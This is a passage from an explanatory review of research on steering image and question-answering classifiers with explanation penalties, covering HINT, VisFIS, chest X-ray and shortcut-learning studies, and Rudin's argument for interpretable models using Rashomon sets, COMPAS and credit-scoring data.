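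The researchers applied the gradient penalty to the network's last convolutional layer, where the image has become a coarse grid of features. Attribution maps from this layer, made with a method called Grad-CAM, show regions instead of single pixels, so they are easier for a person to correct. To make shifted tests, the researchers replaced the background with a uniform average taken either from the agar or from the whole image:

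| Test images | Without corrections | With corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Original background | 99% | 95% |
| Average of the agar | 81% | 87% |
| Average of the whole image | 50% | 82% |

Each figure is the average of the accuracies on healthy and diseased leaves, so 50% is no better than guessing. The corrected model did better in both shifted tests, which is good evidence that it relied less on the agar. But the benefit was 6 percentage points in one test and 32 in the other, so its size depends heavily on how the researchers removed the background. On ordinary colour images, accuracy fell from 89% to 87%, and the corrections did not always stop the network from using the background.

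### Which layer, which loss and how many boxes

Most of the early tests used small or artificial datasets. *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations* (Rao, Böhle and colleagues, 2023) compared the main design choices on two large collections of everyday photographs, PASCAL VOC and MS COCO. It used bounding boxes, which are rectangles drawn around each object, instead of careful outlines. It measured the share of positive attribution that fell inside the boxes and the F1 score for naming the objects.

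Penalties at the last layer improved the attribution maps of every type of network tested. Penalties at the input layer give finer detail, and they worked best for B-cos networks, whose design makes each pixel's contribution to the output directly available. On PASCAL VOC, a B-cos network placed 71.7% of its attribution inside the bounding boxes, with an F1 score of 79.4%. The highest share for a standard network was 55.8%, with an F1 score of 69.0%.

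The researchers also proposed a new loss that rewards the share of attribution inside the box. As expected, it did best on that measure, while another loss, which rewards even attribution across the whole box, did best on the overlap between box and map. The new loss is more useful when annotation is careless. Enlarging the boxes by up to 50% hardly affected its results but made those of the other loss markedly worse. This is because a box always includes some background, and only the other loss trains the model to attribute importance to it.

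Few boxes were needed. When 1% of the PASCAL VOC training images (25 photographs) had boxes, the share of attribution inside the boxes rose by up to 23 percentage points, while F1 fell by only 0.3. With boxes on 10% of the images, the results were close to those with full annotation.

The effect on predictions was smaller. Rao and colleagues used Waterbirds-100, a dataset of birds pasted onto backgrounds. In the training images, every waterbird has water behind it and every landbird has land. With bounding boxes on 1% of these images, accuracy on waterbirds pasted onto land rose from 43.4% to 56.1%.

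### Replacing hand-drawn masks

Even a few marks are expensive when only a specialist can make them, as with radiologists' outlines in mammography. Several methods from 2025 and 2026 are designed to learn more from each mark or to work without marks on individual images.

Tao and Shokri (2025), in *Machine Learning from Explanations*, kept the marks but changed how training uses them. They argue that the label loss and the explanation penalty can pull the parameters in opposite directions, so they alternate between training on the labels and adjusting a single added layer so that the features of the full image resemble those of the marked region alone. They trained networks on 50 simple drawings of foxes with triangular heads and cats with round ones, then tested them on plain triangles and circles. Average accuracy was 58.7% with labels only, 61.6% with the 2017 gradient penalty and 77.2%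 with their method. With 1,000 drawings, the figures were 84.6%, 82.2% and 91.6%. Across their datasets, the gradient penalty rarely did better than labels alone. They add that when a developer already knows the shortcut, removing it from the data is simpler than penalising it, which is consistent with the skin lesion results.

The undergraduate thesis *Vision-Language Guided Evidence Alignment for Robust Classification* (Yang, 2026) replaced the masks with maps from a vision–language model, which is trained on images and text together. The developer supplies a phrase for the object (for the bird dataset, "a clean origami of bird") and a list of words for likely backgrounds, and the model produces a map for every training image. The classifier first trains on labels alone. Later in training, a penalty pulls the classifier's own map towards the one from the vision–language model.

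| Test | Labels only | Earlier language-guided method | Yang's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoy digits, average over digits | 45.9% | 73.2% | 96.6% |
| Waterbirds-100, worst combination of bird and background | 40.3% | 57.2% | 84.8% |
| Five cuts of meat, worst class | 48.0% | 57.0% | 60.9% |

Most of the improvement on Waterbirds-100 came from the new training procedure rather than the new maps. When Yang combined the new maps with the older method's gradient penalty, the worst-group score was 40.9%. Combining the older method's maps with the new training gave at least 72.6%. Applying the penalty from the beginning instead of waiting gave 63.4%. The method also tolerated errors in the maps, since inverting 15% of them lowered the score by less than a point.

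Yang chose the settings behind the 84.8% using validation images in which both kinds of bird appeared equally often on land and water. Such images are already a shifted test, which most developers facing an unknown shortcut do not have. Rao and colleagues' validation images had the same perfect correlation as their training images, so the two studies' scores are not comparable. The comparison within the thesis is fairer, because Yang tuned the competing methods on the same images.

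Other methods need neither marks nor a description of the object. *From Attribution to Action* (Hong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trains a second network to produce the masks. Its loss favours a small, smooth region that keeps the classifier's confidence high when everything else is hidden, and makes its predictions uncertain when the region itself is removed. The classifier then learns to match its attributions to that region. Hong and colleagues report better accuracy than six other methods on two collections of photographs, including on images from new sources. They also found that masks from a general-purpose segmentation model could be worse than learned ones, because they sometimes captured the scenery instead of the object. *Batch-CAM* (Ignesti, Moroni and Martinelli, 2025) compares each attribution map with the average image of its class. It also reports better accuracy, but only from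 tests on MNIST and the similar set of clothing pictures.

Neither approach uses human judgement about what counts as evidence, which is a serious weakness when the training data contain a shortcut. If a classifier relies on a hospital tag, a small mask over the tag meets every requirement of Hong and colleagues' second network. If the tag always appears in the same corner, it will also appear in the class average. Yang's method avoids this problem because a person still names the object, without having to draw it.

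Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Where Not to Learn*, also used boxes but changed what the penalty acts on. Their method covers parts of the image to find a small set of regions that is enough to preserve the prediction. It penalises the most important region only if it lies outside the box, and penalises other outside regions according to how much they add, so it does not suppress the whole background equally. As a useful control, other models received the same boxes without any penalty on attributions, for example by using them to paste objects onto random backgrounds. Chen and colleagues report gains in accuracy for image classifiers and, in a single preliminary run, for a model that clicks on items on a screen. They warn that agreement between an attribution map and a box does not prove that the model relies on what is in the box. Establishing that requires controlled tests of the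 model's behaviour.

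## Whether training the explanation changes the decision, from 2019

Much of the evidence on whether an explanation penalty changes a model's decisions, and not just its attributions, comes from visual question answering. In this task, a model gives a short answer to a question about a photograph. The shortcut is usually in the question. For example, a model can answer "What color are the bananas?" with "yellow" without using the photograph, and will usually be right.

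In VQA-CP, a dataset for this task, the most common answer to each type of question differs between the training and test sets. For "What sport ..." questions, it might be tennis in training and volleyball in the test, so a model that has only learned which answers are common does badly.

### Human regions and random regions

In *Taking a HINT*, Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues (2019) trained a model to answer questions about photographs by relying on the parts that people had used. Those parts were identified in an earlier experiment, where people sharpened areas of a blurred photograph until they could answer the question. The experiment covered about 6% of the dataset.

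An object detector first picks out regions of the photograph. The attribution for a region is the gradient of the correct answer's score with respect to that region's features. The penalty compares how the attributions and the human marks rank each pair of regions, and adds nothing to the loss when the rankings agree. If people used the bananas more than the market stall, but the attributions are 0.2 for the bananas and 0.5 for the stall, the pair adds the difference, 0.3, to the loss.

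Accuracy rose from 39.5% to 46.7% on VQA-CP and from 62.9% to 63.4% on an ordinary test. When the researchers applied the same penalty to attention weights instead, accuracy on VQA-CP was 39.4%. They argued that the later layers of a network may not use what the attention selects, whereas the gradient depends on the whole network. They concluded that their model was using the regions people had used.

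Some of their figures fit that conclusion poorly. The rank correlation between the model's attributions and the human marks, which would be 1 for identical rankings, rose only from −0.09 to 0.18. Accuracy also rose much more on yes/no questions (from 45.2% to 67.3%) than on open ones (from 43.0% to 45.9%). A model can improve on yes/no questions just by no longer favouring the answer that was more common in training.

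Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, ran the missing control. They repeated the training with human marks, with reversed marks that favoured the regions people had ignored, and with random marks. The first two columns of figures are for VQA-CP, and the last is for a dataset in which the common answers stay the same:

| Marks used in training | Training accuracy | Shifted test | Ordinary test |
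|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.0% | 40.1% | 64.4% |
| Human | 73.9% | 48.2% | 61.3% |
| Reversed | 71.2% | 48.0% | 60.3% |
| Random | 72.0% | 48.1% | 59.5% |
| Random, changed on every pass through the data | 71.9% | 48.1% | 59.4% |
| None, but with all answer scores pushed towards zero | 78.0% | 48.9% | 62.6% |

On the shifted test, the reversed and random marks worked about as well as the human ones, and the small differences were not statistically significant. The researchers found the same pattern with another method, which only separates important regions from unimportant ones.

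They attribute the gain to regularisation, which means anything in training that stops a model from fitting its training data too closely. All the variants became less accurate on the training questions. If the model had forgotten which answers were common, it would do better when those answers changed and worse when they stayed the same, and this is what happened. (The slight gain that Selvaraju and colleagues reported on the ordinary test came from training on all the questions, including those without marks.)

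The last row of the table shows a direct test of this account. Shrestha and colleagues trained without the human marks and added a loss term that pushes the scores of all possible answers towards zero, whether or not the model is right. Applying this term to 1% of the training data improved accuracy on the shifted test as much as using the marks did.

Models trained on the human marks were better than the other variants at finding the relevant regions, but even their most influential region was among the three most relevant ones for only 30% of the correct answers. The gain in accuracy didn't depend on this improvement in the attributions. Quintin, reviewing this research on the Alignment Forum, guesses that random marks help by limiting the size of the gradients, so that the model's output changes more smoothly with its input.

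Human marks may have done no better partly because they were poor. *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA* (2024) argues that many training and test questions lack the visual information needed to answer them, for example because the detector has misidentified the relevant object. In another dataset, GQA, matching objects to the marks by location gave an average of 5.4 relevant objects per question, while matching them by meaning gave 2.6, so more than half of the objects matched by location were irrelevant. This is a reason to repeat the experiments with better marks, but it doesn't show that the original explanation for the gain was right.

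It also helps to measure reliance without attributions. *Measuring Faithful and Plausible Visual Grounding in VQA* (2023) proposes running the model on all the objects in a photograph, then on only the relevant ones, and then on only the irrelevant ones. An answer counts as properly grounded only if it stays the same with the relevant objects and changes with the irrelevant ones.

### X-rays where the maps and the predictions disagreed

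If misplaced attributions result from relying on a shortcut, a method that corrects the reliance should usually improve the attributions too. Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) tested this on chest X-rays in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*.

For one task, detecting an enlarged heart, they combined two hospital collections. In the training set, 90% of the patients with the condition came from one collection, and in the test set 90% came from the other. For the other task, detecting pneumonia, they did the same with the direction of the X-ray beam through the patient, either front to back or back to front. They measured the AUC and the overlap between the most highly attributed pixels and the marked region, where 1 is a perfect match.

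| Training | Heart: AUC | Heart: overlap | Pneumonia: AUC | Pneumonia: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Scrambling everything outside the mark | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| Matching internal features of the full and scrambled images | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| Penalty on the gradient of the difference between class scores | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
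| Gradient penalty from 2017 | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.11 |

The AUC of 0.20 is far worse than guessing because the model had learned to use the beam direction, and its relationship to disease was reversed in the test. Matching the internal features raised the AUC to 0.68, although the attributions moved slightly further from the marks. The penalty on the difference between class scores produced the best attributions for pneumonia, but the model still did no better than guessing.

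Viviano and colleagues also created an artificial task, counting crosses in an image with a misleading square in one corner. On that task, overlap and AUC did improve together. The X-ray shortcut was harder to isolate because the beam direction affects the lungs as well as the shoulders and torso. A model can therefore use the shortcut while its attributions stay inside the marked region.

The X-ray results come from small training sets (5,542 and 2,696 images) and unusually large shifts, and the researchers caution against drawing a general conclusion from them. For the heart task, the mark was only a circle that excluded the edges of the image, so it was a crude guide to the evidence. When the pneumonia data contained no shortcut, matching the internal features made the model worse, lowering its AUC from 0.76 to 0.60.

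### Marks that did better than random ones

Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022), in *VisFIS*, returned to visual question answering and found that human marks could help more than random ones. Their method adds four terms to the ordinary loss:

| Term | What lowers the loss | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | Giving the right answer from the marked regions alone | Cross-entropy on the marked regions |
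| Uncertainty | Giving every answer the same probability when the marked regions are missing | Divergence from equal probabilities |
| Invariance | Small attributions outside the marks | Sum of the absolute attributions there |
| Alignment | Attributions that match the marks | 1 − cosine similarity |

Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of numbers are in the same proportions. Suppose a photograph has three regions, with marks of (1, 0, 0) and attributions of (0.6, 0.8, 0). The cosine similarity is 0.6, so the alignment loss is 0.4. The invariance loss is 0.8 because the second region is unmarked but has an attribution of 0.8.

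Sufficiency and uncertainty use the marks to make new training inputs, which changes the evidence available to the model. Invariance and alignment act on the attributions without changing the inputs.

Ying and colleagues tested the method on three datasets in which the common answers changed. One of them, CLEVR-XAI, consists of computer-generated scenes with exact marks. The figures below are for accuracy on the shifted tests:

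| Training | CLEVR-XAI | GQA | VQA-HAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 36.8% | 31.8% | 28.8% |
| Labels, with random regions hidden | 39.1% | 31.7% | 29.3% |
| VisFIS, human marks | 43.8% | 34.9% | 31.2% |
| VisFIS, random marks | 33.3% | 29.9% | 27.5% |

Training with random marks produced a worse model than training on labels alone, so simple regularisation can't explain the gain from human marks. Human marks also improved accuracy on the ordinary tests, as Shrestha and colleagues had said proper grounding should. Selvaraju and colleagues' method brought no significant improvement on these datasets.

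Ying and colleagues then examined 4 million individual predictions on CLEVR-XAI to see when plausible explanations accompanied right answers. They judged faithfulness with the two deletion tests used in ERASER. Among the most faithful explanations, the model was right about 90% of the time when the explanation closely matched the human marks, and about 12.5% of the time when it matched them very poorly. Among unfaithful explanations, the match was almost unrelated to accuracy. They suggest that marks help by making faithful explanations more plausible, but acknowledge that these correlations do not establish a cause.

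In their comparison of the four terms, however, the most accurate model had less plausible explanations on average than the model trained on labels alone. Alignment alone raised the average rank correlation between attributions and marks from 0.29, the figure for labels alone, to 0.37, and raised accuracy on the shifted test to 41.6%. Using all four terms gave the highest accuracy, 43.8%, but the correlation fell to 0.23.

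The researchers also asked whether a developer without shifted data could predict a model's accuracy on it from other measurements. Across their CLEVR-XAI models, accuracy on ordinary data had a correlation of 0.863 with accuracy on shifted data. Adding measures of sufficiency, invariance and uncertainty gave a correlation of 0.852, so these measures did not improve the prediction.

### Four measurements of the same models

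In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) separated the effects of the four terms. They pasted pictures of clothing onto small photographs and trained models to name the item, with its exact outline as the rationale. They then added one of three shortcuts: a coloured patch in the top-left corner, the type of background photograph, or a colour tint over the whole image. The shortcut matched the correct class in 50%, 80% or 95% of the training images. In the shifted test, it matched in 10%, which is chance level for ten classes.

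They used ResNet18, a convolutional network that they trained from scratch, and a vision transformer already trained on a large collection of photographs. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and combines them using attention. For each model, they added the VisFIS terms one at a time and then all together, and asked four questions.

Sufficiency, which trains the model on the clothing alone as well as on the full image, raised accuracy on the shifted test by an average of up to 4.8 percentage points. Invariance and alignment raised it by at most 1.6 points. The largest gains came where the shortcut was strong and separate from the clothing, as with the patch. Sufficiency helped less with the tint, which also covers the clothing and so remains when the background is removed. Uncertainty rarely helped, and combining the terms did not reliably add their benefits. Without a shortcut,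 none of the methods made a noticeable difference.

To measure whether the models relied less on the shortcut, the researchers tested each model on images containing only the clothing and on images containing only the shortcut, and subtracted the second accuracy from the first. Sufficiency again produced the most consistent improvement, mainly for patches and strongly predictive backgrounds. This comparison somewhat favours sufficiency, because the clothing-only test images have the same plain background as the extra images used in sufficiency training. The accuracy gains on the shifted test don't have this problem, because those images are complete.

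Invariance and alignment moved the most attribution onto the clothing, raising its share by up to 14 points on average. Sufficiency had a smaller effect. The researchers made attribution maps with six methods, three based on gradients and three based on hiding parts of the image. The improvement was clearest for the gradient methods, which resemble the attributions used in the penalty. It was weaker and less consistent for the methods that hide parts of the image. If the models had come to rely more on the clothing, both kinds of map should have shown it.

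**Did the explanations become more faithful?** To find out, the researchers altered the pixels in order of attribution, from highest to lowest and then from lowest to highest. If a map is faithful, altering the highest-ranked pixels should quickly change the model's answer, while altering the lowest-ranked ones should leave it unchanged for longer. Their score is

Σᵢ (Lᵢ − Mᵢ) × ((n − i + 1)/n)³

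where n is the number of steps. At step i, Lᵢ is 1 if the model still gives its original answer when the lowest-ranked pixels go first, and 0 otherwise. Mᵢ is the same for the highest-ranked pixels. The cubed factor gives most weight to the early steps: with 20 steps, it is 1 at the first and about 0.17 at the tenth.

This score did not rise and fall with any of the other three results. Invariance and alignment raised it in some settings but not others. When the background matched the class in 95% of training images, sufficiency made ResNet18 more accurate on the shifted test and more reliant on the clothing, but the score fell for all six kinds of map.

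A model that relies on poor evidence can also get a high faithfulness score. Before any correction, a map that highlights the coloured patch can be very faithful because the model relies on the patch. With the strongest patch shortcut, using all four terms improved ResNet18's accuracy, reliance and plausibility but lowered its faithfulness. Dembinsky and colleagues suggest that the attributions had shifted towards the clothing more than the model's decisions had.

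The dataset is artificial, and few real rationales separate the evidence from everything else so exactly. The researchers also tried five strengths for each term and reported the one with the highest accuracy on the shifted test. Most developers would have no such test to help them choose, as with Yang's settings. Picking the best of five results tends to exaggerate a gain, which matters more for the 1.6 points than for the 4.8. Because the researchers chose the strengths for accuracy, other strengths might have produced more plausible or more faithful explanations. They report that other strengths did improve plausibility more consistently, but that invariance and alignment still produced the most plausible explanations.

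### Why an optimised explanation becomes a poor measure

Dembinsky and colleagues explain their results with Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. An attribution may be a useful clue to what a model relies on if the model wasn't trained to produce good attributions. Once the attribution is part of the loss, training can reduce the loss by changing the attribution alone.

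Suppose a model's score for a disease is 3 × tag + 1 × lesion, where each cue is either 0 or 1. The slopes are 3 and 1, so the lesion receives 25% of the attribution. Training could raise that to 100% by removing the tag from the formula, but this would increase the label loss because the tag predicts the disease well at the training hospital.

The network could instead replace 3 × tag with a step that rises from 0 to 3 between the two tag values and is flat (saturated) at both. The lesion then receives 100% of the attribution, but every training image keeps exactly the same score. This satisfies the explanation penalty without increasing the label loss, so training favours it over removing the tag. Expected gradients would detect this particular step.

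Other researchers have produced misleading maps on purpose. *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation* (2019) describes altering a trained model so that its attribution maps change while its accuracy stays about the same. In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (2019), Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues instead changed the image in ways people could hardly see. They could make the map show almost anything they chose while the model's output stayed nearly constant. A developer who adds an explanation penalty isn't trying to deceive anyone, but these results show that the map can change a lot without a large change in the decision.

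Quintin proposes a way to test how easily a model can evade an attribution method. The developer marks every feature that could help with the task and penalises the model for relying on any of them, until the attributions on those features are close to zero. If the attributions are reliable, accuracy should collapse. If the model still classifies well, it must be using information the attribution method fails to detect.

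### Targets drawn from physics

Dembinsky and colleagues still accept that attribution penalties can be useful when the rationale reflects a known cause. They cite *Trustworthy AI-based crack-tip segmentation using domain-guided explanations* (Talies, Breitbarth and Melching, 2025), in which a network locates the tip of a growing crack from measurements of how the surface of a test sample moves under load. An earlier network's attributions had highlighted the path of the crack, where the measurements often contain errors.

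Fracture mechanics has an established formula for the stress around a crack tip. Talies and colleagues fitted it to each set of measurements and used the areas of high stress as the target for the attributions. This gives the target a physical basis and avoids marking each example by hand. They first trained the network on labels alone for 30 passes through the data, then added an alignment penalty. If the penalty was too strong, predictions got worse within a few passes and rarely recovered.

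They report that the physical targets improved generalisation, which they measured as the share of samples in which the network marked exactly one connected patch as the crack tip, whether or not the patch was in the right place. Dembinsky and colleagues also include the study among those showing that guidance can reduce performance in some settings.

As a control, Talies and colleagues trained other networks with misleading targets, such as a small square in the bottom-right corner. The attributions matched these targets less closely than the physical ones, so training couldn't shift them arbitrarily. But it did shift them towards the corner, and the predictions remained good.

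## Whether restricting the evidence costs accuracy, from 2019

Correcting the leaf-disease network lowered its accuracy on ordinary images from 99% to 95%. Many developers expect a loss like this whenever they limit the evidence a model can use. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks they are often wrong. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), which became a journal article in 2019, she argued that courts, hospitals and lenders should avoid black boxes when their decisions seriously affect people.

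She uses "black box" to mean a model that is too complicated for anyone to follow or that its owner keeps secret. She wants developers to use interpretable models instead, which are simple enough for a person to follow the calculation. This is stricter than an explanation penalty, which leaves the model as complicated as before.

### Short rules and credit scores

Rudin's claim about accuracy mainly concerns tables with meaningful columns, such as a person's age and number of previous arrests. One of her examples is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. It needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person. She compared it with a model that predicts an arrest within two years for anyone who meets at least one of these conditions:

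- male and aged 18 to 20
- aged 21 to 23, with two or three prior offences
- more than three prior offences

On data from Broward County in Florida, the two had similar rates of both false alarms and missed cases. A program called CORELS found the rules by minimising

(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules)

If λ is 0.01, an extra rule has to lower the error rate by at least one percentage point to be worth including.

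Experts designed COMPAS by hand, so matching its accuracy doesn't show that three rules can match the best model a computer could learn from the same data. But Rudin cites other studies in which interpretable and standard machine learning methods predicted reoffending about equally well.

A credit-scoring competition in 2018 provides a better test. The organisers, who included the credit-scoring company FICO, asked entrants to build a black box that predicted whether a borrower would default, and then to explain it. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, report these results on the competition's data:

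| Model | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random forest | 69.7% |
| Eight-layer neural network | 72.2% |
| Boosted trees | 72.3% |
| Logistic regression | 73.1% |
| Two-layer additive risk model | 73.8% |

Random forests and boosted trees both combine many decision trees, each a sequence of yes/no questions. The additive risk model, which is interpretable, calculates a small score for each group of related columns and combines the scores. The figures have margins of about two or three points either way, so their order means little. A single decision tree with seven end points also reached about 72%.

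The researchers then scrambled one column at a time and measured how much each model's loss increased:

| Model | External risk estimate | Recent credit inquiries | Revolving debt burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 18% | 1% | 3% |
| Logistic regression | 2% | 2% | 23% |
| Two-layer additive risk model | 1% | 8% | 0% |

Models with nearly the same accuracy relied on quite different evidence, presumably because the columns contain overlapping information about a borrower. A lender who objects to one column may therefore be able to use a model that hardly depends on it, with little or no loss of accuracy.

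### Why a simple model is likely to exist

This is an example of the Rashomon effect, which Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, named after a Japanese film in which witnesses give different accounts of the same events. Breiman's example was choosing five of 30 columns for a linear model. There are about 140,000 ways to choose them, and many of the resulting models usually have an error within 1% of the lowest.

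The Rashomon set contains all the models whose error is close to the best. Write L(f) for the training error of a model f, and L(f*) for the lowest training error of any model under consideration. Then f belongs to the set if

L(f) ≤ L(f*) + θ

The developer chooses θ. If the lowest error is 27% and θ is 0.01, the set contains every model with an error of up to 28%.

Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, asked when this set would include a simple model. If 1% of 100,000 complicated models belong to the set, and the simple models are a random sample of the 100,000, each simple model has a 99% chance of falling outside the set. The chance that 458 simple models all fall outside it is about 0.99⁴⁵⁸, or 1%. If only 0.1% of the models belonged to the set, it would take about 4,500 simple models to make that chance as low.

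The researchers acknowledge that simple models are not a random sample in practice. Another version of the argument assumes instead that every complicated model has a simple model within distance δ, meaning that the two make similar predictions. If the Rashomon set has room for four separate balls of radius δ, each ball contains at least one simple model, so the set contains at least four. Rudin and colleagues think the assumption is reasonable for decision trees, because short trees can approximate deeper ones.

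The guarantee depends on errors over all future cases, which a developer can't measure. As an easy check, Semenova and colleagues suggest running several very different methods to see whether they are about equally accurate. If they are, as they are on the credit data, the set may be large and a simple model is worth searching for.

### How noise adds to the number of good models

Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, trace the size of the set to noise, meaning randomness in the labels. For example, two people with identical records can have different outcomes because reoffending may depend on finding a job after leaving prison.

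Suppose one model is wrong in 10% of cases and another in 15%, and random noise then flips 20% of the labels. Each model's measured error becomes 0.2 plus 0.6 times its original error, which gives 26% and 29%. The gap between them shrinks from five points to three, so more models fall within a fixed θ of the best. The measurements also become less certain. With 1,000 test cases, the standard error for the first model rises from about 0.9 points to 1.4.

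Semenova and colleagues argue that this uncertainty makes a complicated model more likely to fit accidents of the training data and do worse on new cases. A careful developer notices this on held-out data and switches to a simpler type of model, such as a shallower tree, which may lower accuracy on the training data but raise it on new cases. The researchers showed on 19 datasets, and proved for decision trees under certain assumptions, that a larger share of models are close to the best among the simpler models.

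The argument therefore relies on the developer's choices as well as on noise. It may not hold if a complicated rule determines every label exactly, because few models may then come close to the best, and a simple one may be much less accurate. Rudin and colleagues point out that anyone who tries to imitate a finished black box with a simple model is in this situation, because the black box's outputs contain no noise.

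### Breiman's forests and Hoadley's scorecard

Breiman himself thought that accuracy and simplicity were in conflict. He gave single decision trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction, and gave random forests an F and an A+. He compared their test errors on ten datasets, including these five:

| Dataset | Random forest | Single tree |
|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 2.9% | 5.9% |
| Diabetes | 24.2% | 25.3% |
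| Types of glass | 22.0% | 30.4% |
| Printed letters | 3.4% | 12.4% |
| Handwritten digits | 6.2% | 17.1% |

The forest made fewer errors on all ten datasets. The diabetes result fits the argument about noise, since the forest was often wrong and the tree was nearly as good. The glass result fits it less well, but that dataset has only 214 examples in six classes, so the high error rates may come from a shortage of data instead of noise.

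Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, replies that Breiman did not compare the forests with the best possible trees. He used CART, a 1984 program that builds a tree by rules of thumb. Newer programs search for the most accurate tree of a limited size, often in seconds or minutes. Her criticism is fair, but she gives no new results for Breiman's ten datasets, so it remains unclear how much of the difference a better tree would remove.

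Rudin also quotes a comment on Breiman's paper by Bruce Hoadley, who worked on credit scores at Fair Isaac (now FICO). Hoadley had found that models using from 27 to 36 characteristics of a borrower did equally well on the test sample. His interpretable scorecard slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 connection weights. Breiman answered that the company's method was an exception, whereas Rudin believes that such results are normal. But Hoadley's evidence and the 2018 competition both concern credit, and many of the other studies she cites come from her own research group.

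Other researchers still describe a trade-off. Guidotti, Cinquini and colleagues (2025) write in *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* that people often have to choose between interpretable models with limited performance and black boxes. They say this as background to their own project, which aims to build models that avoid the choice. Rudin (2018) proposes settling the matter case by case, by requiring organisations that introduce a black box for an important decision to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task.

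### When a restriction helps

A restriction can never lower the best training error a developer could achieve, because every model it allows was available before. It can still improve accuracy on new cases. Suppose a developer chooses among M models using n training examples. By a standard bound, similar to those in the 2019 Rashomon paper, the following holds for all the models at once with probability at least 1 − ε:

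test error ≤ training error + √((ln M + ln(2/ε)) / 2n)

Suppose a restriction reduces M from a million to 100 but raises the training error by one percentage point, and ε is 0.05. With 1,000 examples, the square root falls from 9.4 points to 6.4, so the guarantee improves by about two points. With 100,000 examples, it falls only from 0.9 to 0.6, which is less than the added training error, so the guarantee gets worse. Bounds like this are usually pessimistic, but they show why restrictions help most when data are scarce.

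The bound holds only if the new cases come from the same source as the training data. The comparisons on credit and reoffending have the same limitation. They used test cases from the same dataset or county as the training data, so they don't show how accuracy would compare on cases from elsewhere.

Models that are equally accurate on familiar data can behave quite differently on other data. Rudin and colleagues cite a 2020 study by D'Amour and colleagues, in which changing only the random seed (the number that sets the random choices in training) could dramatically change the final model. If some of the accurate models avoid a shortcut, a developer can choose one of them and lose almost no accuracy.

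This option isn't available when the shortcut is strong. In the tag-and-lesion example, the lesion model's error at the home hospital was 10 percentage points higher than the tag model's, so the lesion model is outside the Rashomon set when θ is 0.01. The developer then has to accept lower accuracy at the home hospital to get higher accuracy elsewhere, as with the leaf-disease network.

Someone also has to notice the shortcut, and a readable model makes this easier. In the Quanta Magazine interview *The Computer Scientist Peering Inside AI's Black Boxes*, Rudin describes helping New York's power company predict which manholes would catch fire or explode. The company's staff saw that one model depended on the number of neutral cables and told her it shouldn't. The cause was a flaw in the database. According to Rudin, the choice of algorithm changed accuracy in that project by at most 1%, while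 understanding and reprocessing the data improved it significantly. A comparison on a fixed dataset would not measure that improvement.

Programs can now list every good model of certain simple types. One of them, TreeFARMS, produced the 1,365 best short decision trees for a dataset on reoffending. An expert can browse the trees and pick one that makes sense, which Rudin and colleagues see as a way to add expert knowledge without retraining the model each time. This gives the expert real control over the evidence the model uses, but the expert can only avoid flaws that are visible in the tree. A column with a sensible name could still contain a shortcut, such as the result of a test that only one hospital orders.

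Rudin accepts that interpretable models also take more work. Finding a good one can be a hard computational problem, and experts have to help decide what counts as sensible reasoning. She told Quanta Magazine that the effort isn't really worth it for low-stakes uses such as advertising.

### Useful evidence that nobody recognises

With plenty of data, how much accuracy a restriction loses depends on whether the permitted evidence contains enough information about the label. If it repeats the information in the forbidden evidence, the model loses little accuracy. This was the case with Metzner and colleagues' pathology reports, from which models learned almost as well after the highlighted phrases were removed. If the forbidden evidence contains information about the label that the permitted evidence lacks, no training method can recover the lost accuracy.

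Suppose the hospital tag is replaced by a faint texture in the lung that no radiologist has a name for and that matches the label in 95% of cases at every hospital. A developer who permits only the lesion sign, which is right in 85% of cases, now loses 10 points of accuracy at the original hospital and about 10 at each new one. With training data from one hospital, the developer can't tell whether a feature is like the texture or like the tag, because both predict the label equally well there. A radiologist would reject both, even though only the tag fails at other hospitals.

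Breiman's work contains evidence that features without an obvious meaning can be useful. He argued that developers should often add features instead of removing them, because each might contain a little information. Multiplying columns together in groups of up to four turns 30 columns into about 40,000 features, most of which would mean nothing to a person. On the handwritten digits in the table above, a support vector machine with features of this kind had an error of 4.1%, compared with 6.2% for the forest. On a larger collection of digits, a forest that used thousands of small geometric features had an error of 0.7%, which Breiman considered close to the limits of human performance.

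The single tree's 17.1% on the same digits doesn't come from recognisable evidence either. A yes/no question about the brightness of one pixel means no more to a person than a product of four pixels does. The comparison therefore shows that combining many small cues improves accuracy, but not whether a model limited to recognisable features such as loops and strokes would be less accurate.

The findings on tables therefore don't carry over directly to images and text, where Rudin agrees that neural networks have brought large gains. She attributes this to labels that are not noisy, since a picture of a chair always contains a chair. Not all medical images have such reliable labels. Some of the Mount Sinai pneumonia labels, for example, recorded only a suspicion of the disease.

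Rudin and colleagues prefer interpretable models but would allow exceptions, including when a black box is 100% accurate, and they give lesion detection in medical images as an example. A perfect score on familiar data would not justify the exception, however, because a model can get that score by using a shortcut.

The Rashomon argument also requires simple models that can approximate the complicated ones, so noise alone would not be enough to extend it to images. In a table, each column already has a meaning, so a short decision tree can be both simple and readable. For images, Rudin notes that it makes no sense to ask for a model that uses only a few pixels. A network has to learn its own features from the pixels, so any restriction has to apply to those features or to how the network uses them.

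## Networks that compare an input with known cases, from 2019
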